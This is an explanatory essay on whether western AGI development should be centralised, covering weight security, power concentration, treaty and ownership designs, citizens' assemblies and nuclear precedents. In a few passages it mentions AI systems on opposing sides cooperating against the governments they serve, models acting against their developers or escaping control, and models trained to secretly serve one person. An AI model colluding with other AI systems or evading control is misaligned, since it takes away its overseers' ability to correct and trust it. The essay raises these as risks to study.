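On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to pay for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's suppliers its top priority rating, a modern version of the AAA rating that Groves could use for urgent orders. Critics objected that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI in a similar way.

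The plan was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch. It was unclear whether the companies would merge or work separately for the government, and who would settle their disagreements.

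Congress has not created such a programme. The closest equivalent is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Trump ordered the department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test ideas and automate research. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The order set a target of 21 August 2026, 270 days after the launch, for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem.

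The mission is still a programme for using AI in science. The energy secretary controls the platform, but the companies keep their own models, staff and release dates. No government has yet tried to run frontier AI development as a single project, so arguments about such a project are predictions.

### Would one project slow the race?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) carefully examines whether to centralise western AGI development, either by merging the projects or by shutting down all but the leader. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of very capable AI.

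A single western project would have no western rival to overtake it, so its managers would have less reason to skimp on safety. Forethought accepts this but expects the effect to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project can race each other, as the Soviet chief designers did under a single government. Regulators could also restrain several companies without merging them. Rivalry has some benefits too, because competitors look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

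The race with China is harder to predict. The larger the American lead, the longer the United States can pause once AI reaches human level, which is when Forethought thinks safety work would be most valuable. Pooling all American computing power might increase the lead, but China could respond by pooling its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is 24 months from AGI and China 30, and that pooling cuts the remaining time by a third. The American lead would grow from 6 months to 14 if only the United States pooled, but shrink to 4 if both did.

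| Case | Months until US reaches AGI | Months until China does | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Only the US pools | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| Both pool | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Both pool, and bureaucracy delays the US by three months | 19 | 20 | 1 |

If both countries speed up by the same proportion, the lead in months shrinks and everyone has less time to prepare. Forethought admits that China may lack the chips to follow, in which case the second row would apply. It also lists things that could slow a merged American project, including less innovation and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

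The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how much time a merger would save. It sped up work that had started with a $6,000 grant and had little other funding, while technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A government AI project would add a commander and perhaps a larger share of the chips.

One advantage of a single programme is that it would be easier to stop. To halt several companies at once, a president would need legal authority over each or their agreement, and each company would worry that another was cheating. But Forethought notes that a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Groves's Manhattan Project continued after Germany, the enemy that had prompted it, surrendered.

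### One vault or several

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without repeating the training. If four companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A single project would therefore be safer from theft as long as its own chance of one was below about 34 percent.

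Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attacks, and attract them sooner. Some of the risk depends on total staff, since a project that combines the staff of four companies has just as many people to bribe. Forethought expects centralising to protect model weights better against criminals and small states than against China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive. It sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, or force them to protect themselves. Its critics reply that a thief needs only one copy, so several projects are only as secure as the weakest.

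Slowing down AI development requires better security, as does keeping a lead. Paul Christiano, whose research centre gave rise to METR, argued this in an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He thinks there is a good chance that a very powerful model would leak or be stolen if its developer delayed deployment for safety reasons. He wants a pause in algorithmic progress until security and safety methods catch up. This is a strong argument for much better security, but it doesn't show that there must be only one project.

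### More projects, more chances of disaster

Some readers thought Forethought had missed the strongest argument for one project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation, and these readers counted each AGI project as another draw. If six projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of producing a disastrous AI, the chance that at least one does is about 26 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. On these numbers, a single project would have to be more than five times as dangerous as each of the six to be the worse choice.

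As with the curse, shared mistakes lower the figure, which falls to 5 percent if all six projects would fail together. The companies hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so the true figure is probably between 5 and 26 percent.

The argument also assumes that other AI systems could not contain a bad one. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares AI defences to police cars, which the police need because criminals have cars. If other projects' AI can contain a bad one, having several projects is a protection as well as a danger. But she warns that armies would come to depend on AI systems trained in broadly similar ways, and that badly trained systems on opposing sides might cooperate against the governments they serve.

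This disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Forethought's writers put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Suppose that centralising would remove a fifth of that risk but raise the chance that a few people seize permanent power from 5 to 10 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing control is above 25 percent, because a fifth of 25 percent equals the 5 points added to the risk of a seizure of power. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Someone with his figure and these assumptions would favour one project, although Christiano himself calls for a pause.

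### What a single project would control

Forethought's best guess, with great uncertainty, is that centralising AI development in one project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as training a model to secretly serve one person. Without competitors, the project would also have little reason to sell its best systems, so other people would have much weaker AI than its owners. The government would also be closely involved, whereas a president could give only limited attention to each of several projects.

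The most developed proposal for a merged project with safeguards would allow it only to train base models and test them for safety. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Its founding law could also forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. If there were several projects instead, a matching safeguard would require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

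Forethought doubts that the safeguards on a single project would hold. A company with competitors shares its technology because it would otherwise lose customers, but a monopoly shares it only because a rule requires it to, and whoever controls the monopoly may be able to change the rule. The National Science Board also had strong powers on paper. Still, how well a project is designed may matter more than how many projects there are, and Forethought recommends working on good designs for both a single project and several.

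Forethought disagrees with people who think the debate is pointless because training costs will force everyone into one project. It argues that if the income from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. A leader whose AI improves itself might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up, but Forethought thinks governments could prevent this by making the leader sell older models to its competitors.

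### Rulers who need fewer people

The fear of concentrated power rests on the fact that rulers have long needed other people to carry out their orders. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel soldiers seized Berlin, but civil servants would not work for him, a general strike shut the city down, and he fled within days. In August 1991 the men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

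Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one of them does is 98 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance falls to 18 percent. The protection depends on how many people are involved, so it can weaken even if they are just as decent.

A lawful leader could gain in the same way. Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) argues that human limitations held back every earlier expansion of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. A model that follows the president's wishes could read every case file in the government, which no president can do.

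*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people could lose influence without anyone plotting it. Economies and states have served human interests because they needed people to take part. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content, and the companies could use their wealth to influence policy and opinion in favour of replacing more people. This argument does not particularly support having several projects, because Kulveit and colleagues expect managers who replace people to outcompete those who refuse, and more competition would make that happen faster.

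Power today is far from equal, but it is more widely spread than in these scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns even 1 percent of the world's income. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes how citizens could use cheap AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. That would make voters better informed and elections a stronger check. It would not replace the power to refuse, which Kapp's civil servants had and which matters most when a ruler has stopped caring about elections.

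### A 23 percent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is an even chance that both happen, the risk is about 11 or 12 percent, not counting the separate danger from AI that nobody controls.

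The inputs are one author's judgements. Nonplus combined direct guesses about each route with a simple model based on more detailed guesses, and gives wide ranges. The total is therefore much less informative than the reasons for ranking one route above another. Routes involving a head of government make up most of the 23 percent. Nonplus gives the most weight to an authoritarian state pulling ahead of its democratic rivals in AI and to an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

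Those rankings support arguments both for and against a single project. Someone who mainly fears an autocracy winning has a reason to want a strong American lead, and so perhaps a merged project. But a merged project would put a president and the leading AI developers in one organisation, which is most of what the other large route requires. It would also weaken the obstacle that keeps the company figure low, because the government would be the project's partner instead of watching it from outside.

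### An international project

Several governments could build AGI together so that none of them controlled it alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and ban all other training of frontier models in their territory. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and promises that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty.

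Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The treaty would set aside 10 percent for countries that keep the rules, and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the American government could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

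The second of those conditions would be the main limit on US control. Companies and private investors could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a major decision.

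The treaty also includes measures meant to protect the allies if an American government broke the agreement. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These measures would make a takeover slower and more visible. But American engineers would still know how to build the model, and a government with half the data centres could use that knowledge to train another.

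Forethought acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. An international project would probably be more bureaucratic than a national one, with more people to guard against spies, and it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Most of the world would have no seat at the founding, which Forethought calls unjust but perhaps unavoidable. The treaty would be interim, with renegotiation due within five years of AGI or by 2045. Intelsat also began with an interim arrangement. The American share of the votes started at about 60 percent, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped any member at 40 percent. But the other countries' share grew because they needed and used more satellites, whereas a country that already controlled AGI might have little reason to bargain.

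Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, has suggested a looser alliance whose members would coordinate to build several AI systems. No single system would then dominate, but members would have to keep pace with one another and each protect its own model weights.

### A partnership between allies and companies

Private companies make most American weapons, but the government still controls much of what they do. According to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the Pentagon is the main buyer, decides who gets a security clearance, puts its own staff in the factories, and can use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. Officials can also stop foreigners from buying control of a contractor.

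Kuiken's contracts for AGI would use the same tools. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a fuller version in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He proposed a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the American government, backed by a close alliance of democracies. The companies would run the research, while the American government would pay for it, guard it and make the big decisions. Allies would have whatever say their agreement gave them.

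Bostrom expects investors to worry that a government with so many ways to pressure AI companies will take their profits or the companies themselves. He points out that AI companies would be more tempting targets than weapons makers because they would earn more and employ fewer people. Defence contractors protect themselves from seizure by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts, but these tactics also give them undue influence over the government that buys from them.

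The history of the atomic bomb gives the allies a reason for caution, because the United States kept its agreement with Britain only as long as it needed British help. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to its use against Japan. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress cut off nearly all sharing of atomic information, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948.

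### A company that anyone can own

Bostrom proposes spreading ownership internationally instead of giving governments seats on a governing body. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including China's, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent. The host government would regulate safety and could block a product, but would promise in law and treaties not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom argues that property law is old, familiar and enforced every day, while a new international body would take years to negotiate. Investors in many countries would also have a personal interest in defending the company's independence, and a rival government with a share of the profits might race a little less hard. He doesn't choose between one company and several.

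The board would decide, subject to the shareholders and the host government's laws. Ordinary investors' influence over it would depend on the voting rules. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand, and the thousand-vote shares could go to the founders. If the founders held 1 percent of all shares, each with a thousand votes, and everyone else held single-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but his structure would allow the founders to hold most of the votes.

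The obvious objection is that richer people have more control over a company. The richest 1 percent of people own almost half the world's wealth, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He asks critics to compare this with the realistic alternatives. An American government project would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96, even if all Americans shared control equally. World share ownership is at 0.90 to 0.92.

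The comparison is fair in terms of money, but it treats votes and shares as equivalent. The shareholders who most need cash are the first to sell, whereas Americans keep their votes when they lose their jobs. This difference matters because AGI might put many people out of work. Bostrom also concedes that China would probably keep its own projects even if it owned shares, since Washington could still forbid the company to sell its best products to China. If progress is very fast, he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, and the company would need regular meetings with a government task force or officials working inside it. The design would then look much like the defence partnership, with more foreign shareholders.

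### A citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, start from the fact that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all agreed that AI should slow down and that none of them could slow it down alone. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They compare the companies, and the American and Chinese governments, to hunters in a story by Rousseau who can together catch a stag that feeds everyone. A hunter who sees a hare may leave to chase it, but only if he no longer trusts the others to stay at their posts.

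Suppose two countries each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A country that believes the other will slow down with probability p can expect 10p from slowing and 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p, from racing, so slowing is better whenever p is above one half. The countries therefore need a reason to trust each other, and Landemore and Tang conclude that a trusted observer could do more than a powerful enforcer.

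Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, instead describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the example, that happens if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 6. If p is the probability that the other side slows, racing is then worth 4 + 8p, which is more than the 10p from slowing for every possible p, so racing is the better choice however much the sides trust each other. A treaty would also need a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it. Which game is right depends on whether a leader would prefer sole control of superintelligence to a slower and safer start for everyone, and leaders may disagree about that.

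Landemore and Tang say that evaluators hired by the companies, working to risk limits the companies set, cannot reassure a rival government. They propose instead a citizens' assembly of ordinary people that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. Their ideal, described in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, is a series of meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, with local referendums. They concede that there may not be enough time for this.

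According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, assemblies are exceptionally well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, where their slowness is an advantage. They are less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. Citizens could decide, for instance, that no company should train a model with more than a certain chance of escaping control, but somebody else would have to estimate that chance.

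Governments have tried assemblies on domestic issues, with mixed results. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. This led to a binding referendum the following year, in which voters approved the change by a two-thirds majority. In France, 150 citizens drawn by lot made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on without filtering, but the process depended on his goodwill, and the government dropped or weakened many of them.

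A world assembly would depend even more on goodwill. If it had 1,000 members drawn from every country in proportion to population, about 42 would be American and 170 Chinese, so the two countries with the most advanced AI would hold just over a fifth of the seats. People elsewhere might therefore see its verdict as fair, but the American and Chinese governments might find it easy to ignore. The assembly would also depend on the people who wrote its questions and chose its expert witnesses, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's citizen committees did. Choosing those people by lot from a published pool would help.

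### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Nearly all these designs borrow something from the history of nuclear weapons, and the two technologies are most alike in what it takes to make them. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A treaty could therefore be based on counting these chips, since they are physical objects.

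The comparison no longer holds once the product exists. A country that steals the design of a bomb still has to make the uranium, but a stolen AI model is already complete. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The thief would still need chips to run many copies at once, so controls on chips would limit the harm. But the owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, in good part because bomb material is hard to make and hide.

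AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. The Army built the first atomic factories, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made bomb material a government monopoly before there was a private industry to object. Companies built today's AI with private money, and they have customers and shareholders around the world. A government that wanted a single project would have to buy or seize these businesses, or persuade them to join, and some of their researchers could leave. Civilians didn't lose the use of anything when the bomb became a state secret, but a single AI project would have to interfere with products that people use for ordinary work.

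Rivals can detect a nuclear test. In September 1949, American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days of the explosion, and Truman announced it that month. An AI company can make a breakthrough that no outside instrument will detect, and there is no agreed standard for deciding when AGI has been reached. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that decision to an expert committee. An agreement on AI would therefore rely more than a nuclear one on people inside the companies, whether evaluators or staff willing to speak out.

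Basu, by contrast, notes that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States had a monopoly, and thinks restraint took hold because other countries got them too. This supports having several AI powers rather than one, but it rests on a single case, in the last days of a world war. Deterrence also depends on fear of retaliation, so it does nothing about a model that acts against its own developers and works poorly against an attack that nobody can trace.

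The closest nuclear precedent for a single world project is the failed Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, and that no country could use a veto to avoid punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. By then the Soviet bomb project was well under way.
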